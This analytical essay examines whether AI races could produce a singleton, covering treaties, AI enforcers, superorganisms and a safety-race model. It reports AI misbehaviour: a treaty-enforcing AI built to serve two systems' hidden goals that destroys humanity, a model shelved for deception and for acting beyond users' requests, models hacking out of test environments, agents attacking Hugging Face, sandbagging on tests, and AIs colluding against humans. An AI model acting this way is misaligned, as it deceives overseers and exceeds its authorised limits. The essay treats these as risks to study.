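Ajeya Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) concludes that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. The company crosses that threshold when it progresses, plausibly because of AI, at twice the fastest pace it sustained before AI contributed much. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment. She adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

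This is good evidence for the first of the four steps but has little bearing on the second. A faster pace widens a lead only if rivals don't speed up too. Suppose Anthropic worked at twice the old pace for a year while a rival that started three months behind stayed at the old pace. At the end of the year, the rival would need another 15 months at that pace to reach the point Anthropic had reached. This is an extreme case, because rivals have AI assistants too.

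The publicly visible gaps also leave out unreleased models. Raschka notes that the laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that someone looking only at public models could see steady progress with one jump, Anthropic's Mythos. The acceleration becomes clear only when internal models are included.

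Outsiders can check little of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove information that could accelerate other developers. Such redaction is reasonable for a company, but it is also a mild version of the third step, in which a leader keeps its rivals from catching up.

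Some leaders of these projects want to avoid the race. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that laboratories adopt common limits and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their systems well enough. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), welcomed the idea and wrote that developers must not let AI improve itself without human oversight.

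### What might stop a leader?

Research may get harder faster than AI can speed it up. Linch (2026) explains in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* that researchers find the easiest ideas first, and that faster thinking doesn't supply more chips for experiments. Doubling overall progress therefore takes much more than doubling research speed.

Whether rising difficulty stops the feedback depends on how quickly it rises. Suppose that each doubling of an AI's ability also doubles the speed of research, and that the first doubling takes a month. If each doubling requires three times as much research as the one before, the first three take 1, 1.5 and 2.25 months, and progress keeps slowing down. If each requires only 1.5 times as much, they take 1, 0.75 and 0.56 months. Progress would then keep speeding up, with any number of doublings fitting into four months, until it met some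 other limit.

Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. However, Mowshowitz says that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Even a year without a bottleneck wouldn't show which of the two cases is closer to the truth.

Followers also have an easier job than leaders because they can copy, an objection Forethought finds fairly convincing. When OpenAI announced its o1 model, it published a graph showing that the model did better when it used more computing power to answer, and that graph alone made similar systems much easier to build. Customers who pay to use a model can train their own on its answers, and a foreign firm that buys a robot can take it apart. Most of the world's factories and workers are also outside the United States, so American AI companies would earn the most by helping, say, German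 manufacturers build new technology in Germany. A government that wanted its economy to outgrow the rest of the world's would have to forbid its own companies some of their most profitable sales.

A group that had seized power in a coup might do this, and so might an alliance that extended today's export controls on AI chips. Leaks might also become rarer once AI systems did all the research, because no employees would know the secrets. Copying also keeps rivals close to the leader only if it is fast compared with AI progress. If rivals copy the leader after three months, the leader is at most 19 per cent ahead when abilities double every year, but can be eight times as capable when they double every month.

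Nuclear weapons can protect a country that has fallen far behind economically. Assadi suggests that a nuclear-armed coalition with 5 per cent of world output could still have considerable leverage over a coalition with the other 95 per cent. A leader facing such a coalition would not be a singleton, because it couldn't remove a threat to its own supremacy. It might remove that threat by learning to block nuclear missiles, and if no one else could block them, it might conquer the world with its own missiles.

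Deterrence is also a poor defence against being outgrown economically. A government can credibly threaten nuclear war over an invasion, but hardly over a rival's economic growth, and no single year of that growth would be an obvious moment to act. The country that fell behind might keep its independence but have no say over what happened in the rest of the solar system.

Rivals that saw a decisive lead coming might try to prevent it by hacking the leading project or bombing its data centres. Forethought leaves military intervention out of its study of growth, so its conclusions apply only if nobody attacks. Hacking would probably get harder as the leader's own AI improved, but its data centres would still be large targets within reach of missiles. Rivals would first have to know how far ahead the leader was. In April 2025, when Forethought published its paper on coups, no law required companies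 to disclose what their internal models could do, and a secretly loyal model could deliberately do badly in tests.

Fear of sabotage gives a leader a reason to hurry, even if safety suffers, and gives rivals a reason to strike early, when they know least about whether the lead will last. Bostrom warns that creating a singleton by force would be dangerous while its opponents still had significant power, and that trying to prevent one could be dangerous too. A government that bombed data centres on a false alarm would start a war over a lead that might have disappeared within months.

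## Could a singleton form by agreement or by merger?

States could avoid both the race and the pre-emptive strike by creating a singleton together, or at least a body strong enough to control the dangerous technology. Bostrom thinks support for a singleton could grow as the problems it would solve become more obvious. He adds that if a singleton would do more harm than good, people who see this may manage to prevent it. AI systems might also combine without a treaty because they do better together.

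### The American plan of 1946

The closest historical attempt was the American plan to control atomic weapons that the financier Bernard Baruch presented to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission in June 1946. Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic energy production, starting with the uranium mines, and would license and inspect the rest. No country could veto the punishment of a violator. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of the ones it had.

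The Soviet Union objected to the order of events, because it would have had to admit inspectors while the United States still had bombs and could judge for itself when the system was good enough. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that all countries first ban atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months, and settle the details of inspection later. Under this plan, the Americans would have given up their bombs before they could know whether anyone else was building any.

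Either side could refuse without expecting much bad faith from the other. Suppose the transition takes five years, and each year there is a 20 per cent chance that the side due to disarm last finds a reason to stop. The transition then finishes only 33 per cent of the time (0.8⁵), and the side that disarms first is left exposed the other 67 per cent.

The Soviet government also expected countries friendly to the United States to dominate the authority, which would have run part of Soviet industry. Stalin had already ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, so he might have refused any terms. The commission approved the plan in December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it could not work without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

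Later treaties had narrower aims and were more successful. Hendrycks credits cooperation against proliferation with stopping several countries from developing nuclear weapons. But the existing nuclear powers kept their arsenals, and a similar AI treaty would let the leaders in AI keep their advantage.

Inspecting AI poses a difficulty that Baruch didn't face with uranium plants, because an inspector with enough access to check an AI model may also be able to copy it.

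### What the recent proposals would create

On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for all AI.) *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that each company promised internal controls, an external auditor to assess them, and a board committee to evaluate the auditors' reports. The accord leaves room for later laws. It is one page long, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), and Trump called it "morally binding". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said it was only "a start".

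Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies have since set a deadline of 31 December for hiring auditors, with control standards and board reviews due in January. Wheeler (2026) objects in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* that the companies can still define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

On 30 November Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed an international "Manchester Compact" on AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, lists its four guardrails: people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks; and AI should serve purposes such as science and medicine and stay out of the hands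 of bad actors. Britain hopes to reach agreement during its 2027 G20 presidency and is putting this ahead of a domestic AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Unlike the Accord, a G20 agreement could include China. But the G20 works by consensus and cannot enforce its members' declarations.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has made a much stronger proposal. It wants to stop anyone from building superintelligence until it is safe to do so. Its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), describes a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would limit the computing power anyone may use to train an AI system, track AI chips to check compliance, and ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes cheating harder to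 detect.

None of these arrangements would have both of Bostrom's powers, though they differ a good deal in how close they come:

| Arrangement | Who would take part | Could it stop a challenger? | What would it control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | UN members | Only a nuclear one, and only if members enforced the penalties | Uranium and dangerous atomic plants |
| White House Accord | Six American companies | No | Nothing, since each company runs its own checks |
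| Manchester Compact | G20 members, if they agree | No, as announced | Nothing directly, though members would share standards |
| Draft treaty on superintelligence | A coalition led by the United States and China | Only an AI project, and only if members acted together | AI chips, large training runs and some research |

The draft treaty would probably need more authority over time. If training methods become twice as efficient every year, after five years a fixed limit on computing power permits systems that would have needed 32 times as much at the start. Somebody must be able to lower the limit, which gives them the power to decide how far a major industry may develop.

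Even a treaty that worked perfectly would not solve most of the evolutionary problem. It would restrict the training of more powerful systems, but companies could keep copying and adapting the systems they already had, and the variants that spread fastest would still take over. The treaty would mainly delay more powerful systems, which could be valuable if the most dangerous competitors have not been built yet.

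### Letting an AI enforce the treaty

A treaty needs somebody to watch for cheating, and governments may not trust any person or country with the job. In one of the two endings of *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, AI systems from the United States and China negotiate an end to an arms race and design a joint successor, Consensus-1, to enforce the peace. Both countries replace their chips with new ones that reveal tampering and run only the joint system. The treaty appears to succeed, but the two older systems had designed Consensus-1 to pursue a compromise between their own hidden goals, and it eventually wipes out humanity.

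The treaty in this story fails even though neither government cheats. People couldn't design the enforcer themselves, so they had to rely on systems they couldn't check.

An older proposal keeps the inspectors separate. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, imagines a world of emulations, which are much like Bostrom's uploads. Two states that distrust each other each supply copies of a mind loyal to them, and the copies work in joint teams that inspect both countries. Several safeguards make this tolerable:

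- The team runs inside an open-source program that protects it from tampering, and all parties can inspect what its members see and hear.
- Messages to the outside must be short and public, which leaves little room for codes.
- Each member has its own way of alerting the world to a violation.
- The program regularly resets the inspectors to an earlier saved state, so they forget any secrets they have seen.

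The resets deal with inspectors who learn enough to copy what they inspect. Separate inspectors also make a conspiracy less likely, provided their faults are independent. If two systems each have an independent 10 per cent chance of being secretly disloyal, the chance that both are disloyal is 1 per cent. If similar training tends to give both the same hidden goal, that chance could be close to 10 per cent.

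However, resetting the inspectors would prevent them from learning from experience, while cheats could keep improving. Ofria's digital organisms beat a test that never changed, and an inspection team restored to the same state every morning might be as predictable as that test. The parties would have to agree on updates to the inspectors, and each update would be another chance to corrupt them.

A public argument began in November 2026 over whether any machine should have such authority. Axios reported, in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI. The article also cited past remarks by Amodei about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly supported keeping humans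 in charge, without naming Anthropic. Anthropic said it trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight.

According to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favours surrendering human free will. He said AI should stay subject to democratic processes and distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

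A treaty-enforcing AI could fall on either side of that distinction. One that only counts chips and reports to governments is completing a task, but one that can shut down a country's data centres against the wishes of every government is governing, at least on that subject, and would violate Burnham's principle that humans must always retain control. An AI that only reports is easier to accept, but it leaves governments to punish violations, and each may wait for another to act.

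### When a moral code enforces itself

Bostrom's self-enforcing moral code needs no central enforcer because its followers favour one another. Suppose this preferential treatment gives an agent 10 units of benefit a year if all its partners follow the code, and obeying the code takes away 6. If a share p of its partners follow the code, the agent's net benefit from obeying is 10p − 6, compared with zero for staying out. The agent therefore gains by joining when p is above 60 per cent.

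Some agents will pretend to follow it. If others detect a pretender with probability m, and then treat it as an outsider, pretending is worth 10p(1 − m) on average. Honest obedience is worth more only if

p > 0.6/m

With an 80 per cent chance of detection, 75 per cent of partners must follow the code before honesty becomes the better strategy. If the chance is below 60 per cent, pretending is better even when everyone else is honest. In *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, Millidge suggests that AI systems might read one another's internal states directly and make deception essentially impossible, which would bring the required share of partners back to 60 per cent.

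The earliest followers lose by joining, because when only a tenth of their partners follow the code, they each gain 1 and lose 6. They can avoid this by dealing mostly with one another. If they do 80 per cent of their business within the group, each has a net gain of 2 from the first day, however small the group is. But another group could do the same with a different code, and the world might end up with two competing blocs that each enforce their own rules.

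The mechanism also doesn't guarantee that the code is good. If biological humans had little to offer, a rule against trading with them could spread in the same way as a rule against breaking promises. Exclusion also doesn't threaten an agent that doesn't need partners, so a self-sufficient power-maximiser could ignore the code unless the code's followers were willing to use force.

### Copied minds that act as one

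Competition might also produce larger and larger units without anyone planning it. Shulman's main argument is that selection among emulations would favour superorganisms, groups of related copies whose members are willing to sacrifice themselves for the group's aims.

A workforce is much more productive if its members are willing to be deleted. An emulation that works for two-thirds of the day, at an average of 60 per cent of its best performance, does 40 per cent of what it could do if it were always at its best. A superorganism can save one member at its peak, run a copy for half an hour, delete that copy and start a fresh one. It then gets two and a half times as much work from the same computer. This means deleting 48 copies a day, and an emulation that cared about its own survival would try to escape.

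Shulman expects larger gains from experiments. A superorganism could teach thousands of copies by different methods, use the best copy as the template for the next generation and delete the others. It could also limit the supply of its best workers, and so earn enough to pay for more experiments. It would not have to rely on copyright law to stop its members from copying themselves.

Few people today would agree to be deleted and replaced by an earlier copy of themselves, but a few might be enough, since they could be copied without limit. Shulman cites a survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Someone who holds this view may think that being replaced by last night's copy is no worse than forgetting an evening. Others might accept deletion for a cause,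 as soldiers accept the risk of death.

In Shulman's market argument, as in Bostrom's scenarios, copying drives wages down until they barely cover the rent of a computer. If a computer rents for $100 a day, an ordinary emulation that earns $100 a day just survives. A superorganism whose members each earn $250 a day can offer more than $100 for the same computer, so the ordinary emulation can no longer afford to run.

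A government that forbade all this would fall behind its rivals, like the bloc that taxed type B, and would face opponents with much less to fear from war. In Shulman's example, a first strike destroys the other side completely, but retaliation kills 90 per cent of the attacker's population. A society of individuals would consider that a catastrophe, but a superorganism could restore its numbers from saved copies as it built new hardware. If hardware doubled every two weeks, this would take less than seven weeks.

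Shulman concludes that superorganisms would come to predominate unless a singleton controlled the competition, and that they would also make a singleton easier to create. A government could staff its army and police with copies of one trusted mind, replace them before their loyalties changed, and assign a copy to watch each resident. It could use them to enforce a liberal constitution or a permanent tyranny, so superorganisms also increase the danger of a bad singleton.

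The economist Robin Hanson disagreed in Overcoming Bias' *Shulman On Superorgs*. In both evolution and human history, loyalty has been strong within small units and much weaker within large ones. The parts of one brain share values more closely than the members of a species do, and a firm's staff share them more closely than a nation's citizens do. Hanson thinks that maintaining common values takes a lot of resources, because the parts of a large system adapt to different circumstances and their values may change too. If copying reduced the resources needed, organisations might become somewhat larger, but still far too small for one to run the world.

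Hanson also doubts that constant replacement would be so productive. Copies that do different jobs learn different things, and it may be impossible to merge what they learn into a single mind. A superorganism that keeps returning to one template has to use a good all-rounder where a rival uses specialists. Ordinary contracts could also provide most of the same gains. Before being copied, an emulation could agree that the copy would end when it no longer earned enough to cover its costs. A society of emulations would need property rights anyway, to stop unrelated emulations from robbing one another, so applying them within a family of copies would add little expense.

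A reader commenting on the post questioned whether shared values were the right thing to look for. If every copy believes that the individual comes first, they all share a value, but none of them will volunteer for deletion. The thing to look for is whether each copy puts the group's needs above its own.

Hanson seems right that the market argument doesn't lead to a single worldwide superorganism. But contracts work only where somebody enforces them, and nobody reliably enforces them between great powers. Shulman's joint inspection teams could still help there. Hanson's objection about specialists applies less to them, because an inspector doesn't have to be the best at every job. A world of many superorganisms that monitored one another under a treaty would be closer to a singleton formed by agreement than to one formed by merger.

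### A coalition against the strongest

Hendrycks suggests that AI systems, with human help, could form a coalition to restrain selfish AIs while keeping their different goals. He calls it an AI Leviathan, after Thomas Hobbes's name for a state to which people give up power in return for protection. He compares it to the way human groups restrain bullies. Among capuchin monkeys, the strongest male takes the best food and the mates. Human groups are often less despotic because weaker members band together against anyone who tries to dominate them, which the anthropologist Christopher Boehm called a reverse dominance hierarchy. Weapons help them, since a small person with a pistol can defeat a large one. Hendrycks wants developers to build the technical means for cooperation among AIs early, to avoid repeating the mistake of the internet's designers, who ignored security and left engineers to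 patch it ever since.

If the coalition could defeat any challenger, it would have the first of Bostrom's two powers. It might never tax anyone or draw a border, but nothing would stop it from doing so.

Hendrycks admits that other agents can restrain the strongest one only while no single agent is stronger than all the others combined. In practice the limit may be tighter. Suppose the strongest AI has 40 units of power and twelve other agents have 5 each. Together the twelve have 60, enough to restrain it. If four stay neutral, the remaining eight only match it, so the strongest AI needs to keep just a third of its opponents neutral. Power is often distributed very unevenly, and Hendrycks points out that an AI may be so hard to destroy that weaker agents have no equivalent of the pistol, which lets a weak person kill a strong one.

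The other danger is that the AIs collude against humans. If one of the twelve agents in the example is humanity, the other eleven still have 55 units, enough to restrain the strongest AI without human help. They would have no military reason to keep humans in the coalition. Hendrycks proposes making AIs depend on people, as corals depend on the algae that live inside them and supply most of their food. Developers might design AIs that can't function properly unless humans are doing well. But AIs would be more efficient without this dependence, so selection would favour any that lost it. Hendrycks therefore treats it as a short-term measure. He still thinks it plausible that a group of AIs with differing goals would be less dangerous than one powerful AI.

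### When joining beats staying out

Millidge suggests that agents may end up merging completely. In Millidge's account, the ancient Egyptians never conquered the world, even though conquered land provides soldiers who can conquer more, because a pharaoh had to rely on generals who might seize the throne and officials who might keep the taxes. An AI ruler could instead send a copy of itself and stay in constant contact with it.

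Suppose each province brings in 10 units of revenue, while governing the first adds 1 unit of cost, the second adds 2, and so on. Expansion stops paying after the tenth province. If AI cuts these costs by nine-tenths, expansion pays up to the hundredth. In a world with 80 provinces, one ruler could then profitably hold all of them. A singleton could therefore form even if coordination still has a cost, as long as that cost is low enough for the size of the world.

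A singleton could grow through voluntary merger instead of conquest. Millidge compares this to single cells evolving into animals, and imagines separate minds joining into a "super-mind" because membership is worth more than independence. Each new member makes joining more attractive to the rest. Once everyone has joined, nobody gains by leaving, so Millidge thinks the probability of a singleton should rise over time. If a divided world had a 1 per cent chance of merging each year, and the merger were permanent, the chance that it had merged would be 63 per cent after one century and over 99 per cent after five centuries.

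That calculation assumes the merger is permanent. If a merged world had a 1 per cent chance of breaking up each year, the long-run probability of the world being merged would be only 50 per cent. A member that put its own growth first might cause a break-up. Millidge's alternative is modelled on the slime mould, whose cells live separately, gather to reproduce and then disperse. Minds that merged only for particular projects would compete again between them.

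Millidge is fairly hopeful about the values of a super-mind that forms by consent. An AI that seizes power can have any goal, including making paperclips, but a super-mind has to offer terms that other minds will accept. He compares this to liberalism, which let people with different beliefs cooperate and helped liberal societies outcompete most others in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries.

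However, if agents merge by consent, those with the most to offer get the most influence. A paperclip-maker that owned a tenth of the world's resources could demand that the super-mind use roughly a tenth of them for paperclips. Late joiners would get worse terms as the world outside the super-mind shrank, and humans might be too slow to join at all. Millidge suggests connecting human brains directly to computers so that people can take part.

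The values that go into a merger also depend on what happened before it. Shulman thinks emulations would probably create a singleton if they could, to escape the pressure to adopt risky changes to their own minds. But by then selection might already have given them values that people would find alien. He recommends carefully choosing and testing the earliest emulations to shape their character, because the copies that later negotiate a singleton would descend from them.

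## What does the race to create a singleton select for?

A singleton is supposed to stop competition from determining which values survive. If it forms because one competitor beat the rest, competition has already determined whose values the singleton starts with. Assadi describes this as one way to reach an evolutionary future. Competition can change what the actors want. If one of them later gains the power to stop competing and choose the future, it will choose by the values it has by then.

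The result could last a very long time. Values in human societies change partly because people die and their successors disagree with them. AI systems need not age, as Assadi points out, and error correction could let them preserve complicated goals indefinitely. Life extension might do the same for human leaders. These technologies would preserve good and bad goals equally well, so a lot depends on what the winner is like when the race ends.

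### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

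A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ. Undercutting the leader in this way is worth almost s − Δ to the follower, and letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). Undercutting therefore pays when

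s − Δ > s(1 − e), or s > Δ/e

The leader can prevent this by lowering its own safety to Δ/e, which is the level the paper gives. (If the lead is larger than the enmity, the leader can be completely safe.)

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, a completely safe leader would lose, because the follower could win with a safety of almost 0.8 and prefers that to the payoff of 0.5 it gets if the leader succeeds. To win, the leader has to lower its safety to 0.4, where the follower's payoff is 0.2 whether it undercuts or not. This means a 60 per cent risk of disaster. If enmity halves to 0.25, the leader's safety rises to 0.8 and the risk falls to 20 per cent. Doubling the lead instead has the same effect.

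Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but the two teams' enmities have different effects here. The follower's determines how far the leader must cut its safety to win, and the leader's determines whether winning is worth that much risk. In the first example, a leader with no enmity would do better to stay completely safe and lose, because the follower would then succeed with a probability of almost 0.8, whereas the leader would succeed with a probability of 0.4 if it cut its safety and won.

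Distrust has the same effect as enmity. Suppose the follower's enmity is only 0.25, but it believes the leader takes a third fewer precautions than it really does. The follower then values a win by the leader at 0.75 × ⅔s, or 0.5s, as if its enmity were 0.5, and the risk is back to 60 per cent. Convincing a rival that one's precautions are real can therefore reduce the risk as much as improving relations with it.

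### What the teams know, and how many there are

The paper compares three situations: teams know nobody's capability (including their own), only their own, or everyone's. It draws capabilities at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. When µ is small, teams gain more by cutting safety than by being good at the work. For µ = 2, the formulas give these risks of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody's capability known | Only own capability known | Everyone's capability known |
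|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In every row, the race is safest when teams know no one's capability, including their own. Knowing everyone's capability is usually the most dangerous case, because teams that know they are almost level also know that a small cut in safety could decide the race. But when µ and enmity are both low, it can be safer than each team knowing only its own capability.

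Adding teams raises the risk throughout the table, except when teams know only their own capability and µ is high. With µ = 5 and an enmity of 0.5, the risk falls from 3 per cent with two teams to 1.3 per cent with five, because only weak teams take risks in that situation and the most capable of five teams is rarely weak.

The finding about information seems to count against greater openness, but the model leaves out voters and governments, who can restrain a company only if they know what it is doing. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), Joe Benton, who was moving to METR, wanted AI companies to disclose more about how fast their systems are improving. In the model, such disclosures could make the race more dangerous. Benton also wanted independent assessments of each company's safety measures, which could reduce distrust between rivals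 without revealing who is ahead.

The model's least realistic assumption is that the race has a single finish line. Companies release one AI system after another, and a company that loses one month can win the next. The leading companies are almost level by public measures. In the model, companies this close would take almost no safety precautions, but these companies plainly take some.

### Adapting to a race and being selected by it

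When every team's capability is known, the most capable team in the model always wins. The race therefore selects for capability rather than recklessness, though it makes the winning team behave recklessly. If that team cut its precautions only to stay ahead, it could restore them once it no longer had competitors.

The race selects for hostility when teams differ in enmity and don't know how capable anyone is. Suppose two teams have enmities of 1 and 0.5, and µ is 1. If each does the best it can given the other's choice, the more hostile team chooses a safety of 0.68 and the milder one chooses 0.78. The more hostile team then wins 60 per cent of the time, a modest advantage. If new teams copied the winners and raced again in random pairs, the more hostile teams would grow from half of the total to about 74 per cent after five rounds.

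A race to form a singleton may have many early rounds, in which companies copy whatever worked. Even a weak bias in what the last round selects for matters, because no later contest would correct it.

### AI designs

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what users had asked for without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). People had expected a major improvement, especially on tasks done without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

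An agent that seldom stops to ask for permission gets more done alone, but it is also more likely to do something its owner would have forbidden. OpenAI gave up a planned October launch over this risk, even though its rivals were close behind and the model's independence would have helped sell it. This is good evidence that a developer can select against a competitive design in the middle of a race.

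But a developer can reject only the deceptive designs it detects. Suppose that 20 of 100 candidate designs are deceptive and that tests catch 15 of them, leaving five among the remaining 85, or about 6 per cent. If the developer then releases the best performer, and each deceptive design is three times as likely as an honest one to perform best, the chance of releasing a deceptive design rises to 16 per cent. Without the tests, it would be 43 per cent.

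Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that a private company should not be the one to make it. The company also decides how strict the tests are, and it is under the most pressure to relax them when a rival is about to release something better.

Competition might also favour obedience. Executives at OpenAI and Anthropic have argued that more powerful models seem to follow users' intentions better most of the time, though they accept that such models' failures can be more serious (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). Samuel Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic that works on overseeing AI systems, is less reassured. Marks wrote that models from several developers had recently hacked their way out of test environments and into real companies without being asked,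 and that researchers can only "nudge" AI systems towards better behaviour. Both descriptions could be true of the same models, since customers mostly see the good answers.

### Company policies

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, says in CEOInterviews' *Yoshua Bengio on AI competition* that even companies led by people of goodwill must do what their competitors do or disappear. If so, the survivors would all have similar policies, whatever their founders believed.

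So far there is more evidence of companies changing their behaviour than of careful companies dying out. Benton wrote that competition pushes every leading company to spend too little on safety because falling behind would harm it too much. David Robinson, who led the writing of safety reports for twelve OpenAI launches, resigned in October 2026 with a similar complaint. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), Robinson thought that the company rushed from one launch to the next and left too little room for care. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

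Robinson also criticised the company's reliance on trial and error. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his argument that this approach "guarantees periodic failures", which grow in scale as systems become more capable. Trial and error is a form of selection, since a company keeps the practices that have worked so far. It is bad at removing practices that help every time and fail rarely. Suppose a shortcut saves a month on each release but has a 2 per cent chance of causing a serious accident. A company that takes it ten times gains ten months on a company that never does, and has an 82 per cent chance of avoiding an accident. If five companies each take it ten times, the chance of at least one accident is 64 per cent.

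Accidents make companies more careful, at least for a while. After models acted without authorisation in tests of their hacking ability, OpenAI and Anthropic took steps to pause training while they investigated. But Nolan also reports that both were said to be working on more powerful models meanwhile, and that OpenAI had begun training one on 28 August. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. Investors could reinforce the selection of policies, because a company that raises more money can buy more computing power. They might favour caution if they feared lawsuits, but they might also favour speed if they thought a slower company would lose customers.

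### Who stays and who leaves

Benton left Anthropic in late August 2026. Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned in September, and Robinson followed in October. According to The Brussels Times' *They're 'playing with our lives'* (2026), Coxon had earlier left OpenAI for Anthropic for the same reason, in search of a more cautious approach.

In the resignation thread, Coxon wrote that people at Anthropic understand the stakes but believe that nobody else will act responsibly, so they must get there first. In the race model, this kind of distrust lowers everyone's safety. The belief also affects who stays at a company, because it gives people a reason to stay and work fast, and those who lose it have a reason to leave.

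On 8 October, Bengio published an open letter to researchers, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026). It grants that there are real reasons to stay, above all employees' access to information and resources. Suppose 300 of a company's 1,000 staff put safety first, as do one in ten applicants. If 100 of the 300 leave and the company replaces them, it will have 210 such staff, or 21 per cent. If all 300 leave and the company replaces them, the figure falls to 3 per cent. Benton describes safety researchers who fear that less conscientious people will take their place.

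Bengio argues that safety-minded staff have too little influence to justify staying. He writes that the companies' safety efforts are not slowing the race enough and sometimes conflict with the goal of making the next model easier to ship. People who leave can do useful work elsewhere. Benton's new employer evaluates AI companies from outside, and Bengio's non-profit, LawZero, has more than $200 million from the Canadian and German governments to build AI that people can control. Resignations might also slow a company if the people who leave are hard to replace. This seems more likely for researchers like Coxon, who worked on making models more capable, than for people who write safety reports.

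A company can also change its workforce by dismissing people. Bot Mutiny mentions reports that OpenAI fired three safety researchers over alleged mishandling of sensitive information, though nobody reported a connection to Robinson's departure.

There is also evidence that worried people stay. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon that AI could kill everyone, and put the chance above 10 per cent within a decade. Marks wrote that more senior AI developers tend to be more concerned. One would expect the opposite if the companies steadily lost everyone who was afraid. People with the same concerns have also joined. Carlsmith, for example, moved to Anthropic in November 2025, as *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) explains.

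The race may select for people who accept it despite the danger, rather than people who don't see the danger. Bengio quotes Coxon's description of a kind of fatalism among colleagues, who take the race as given and try to make their own part of it as safe as they can. A company's staff would then understand the danger very well and keep going anyway. A few public resignations can't show that this is happening, since people who stay or join seldom announce their reasons. Surveys that asked staff only about fear wouldn't detect it either.

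### Which coalitions form

A coalition that forms during a race can aim to slow it or to win it. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of the leading companies signed a letter calling for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. Coxon thinks the Hugging Face attack, in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents hacked the model-sharing site, made agreements between American laboratories on the pace of development more viable. But Coxon also thinks the world is not on track to prevent a global race.

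Benton notes that American companies that agreed to hold back together would currently risk prosecution or lawsuits under antitrust law. The law is meant to stop companies from conspiring against their customers, but it also makes a cautious coalition harder to form. A coalition to beat China is easier to argue for. Bengio describes, and rejects, the argument that the United States must be the first to build AI that improves itself because a Chinese lead would be an unacceptable threat.

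Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge, because fewer teams usually means less danger and joint projects can reduce enmity. The benefit depends on how the merged groups feel about those left outside. When everyone's capability is known, five teams with an enmity of 0.5 face a 45 per cent risk in the example above. If they merged into two blocs with an enmity of 1, the risk would still be 42 per cent. An alliance held together by fear of an outsider could easily raise enmity in this way, because the members who fear the outsider most are the most eager to join and the slowest to make peace.

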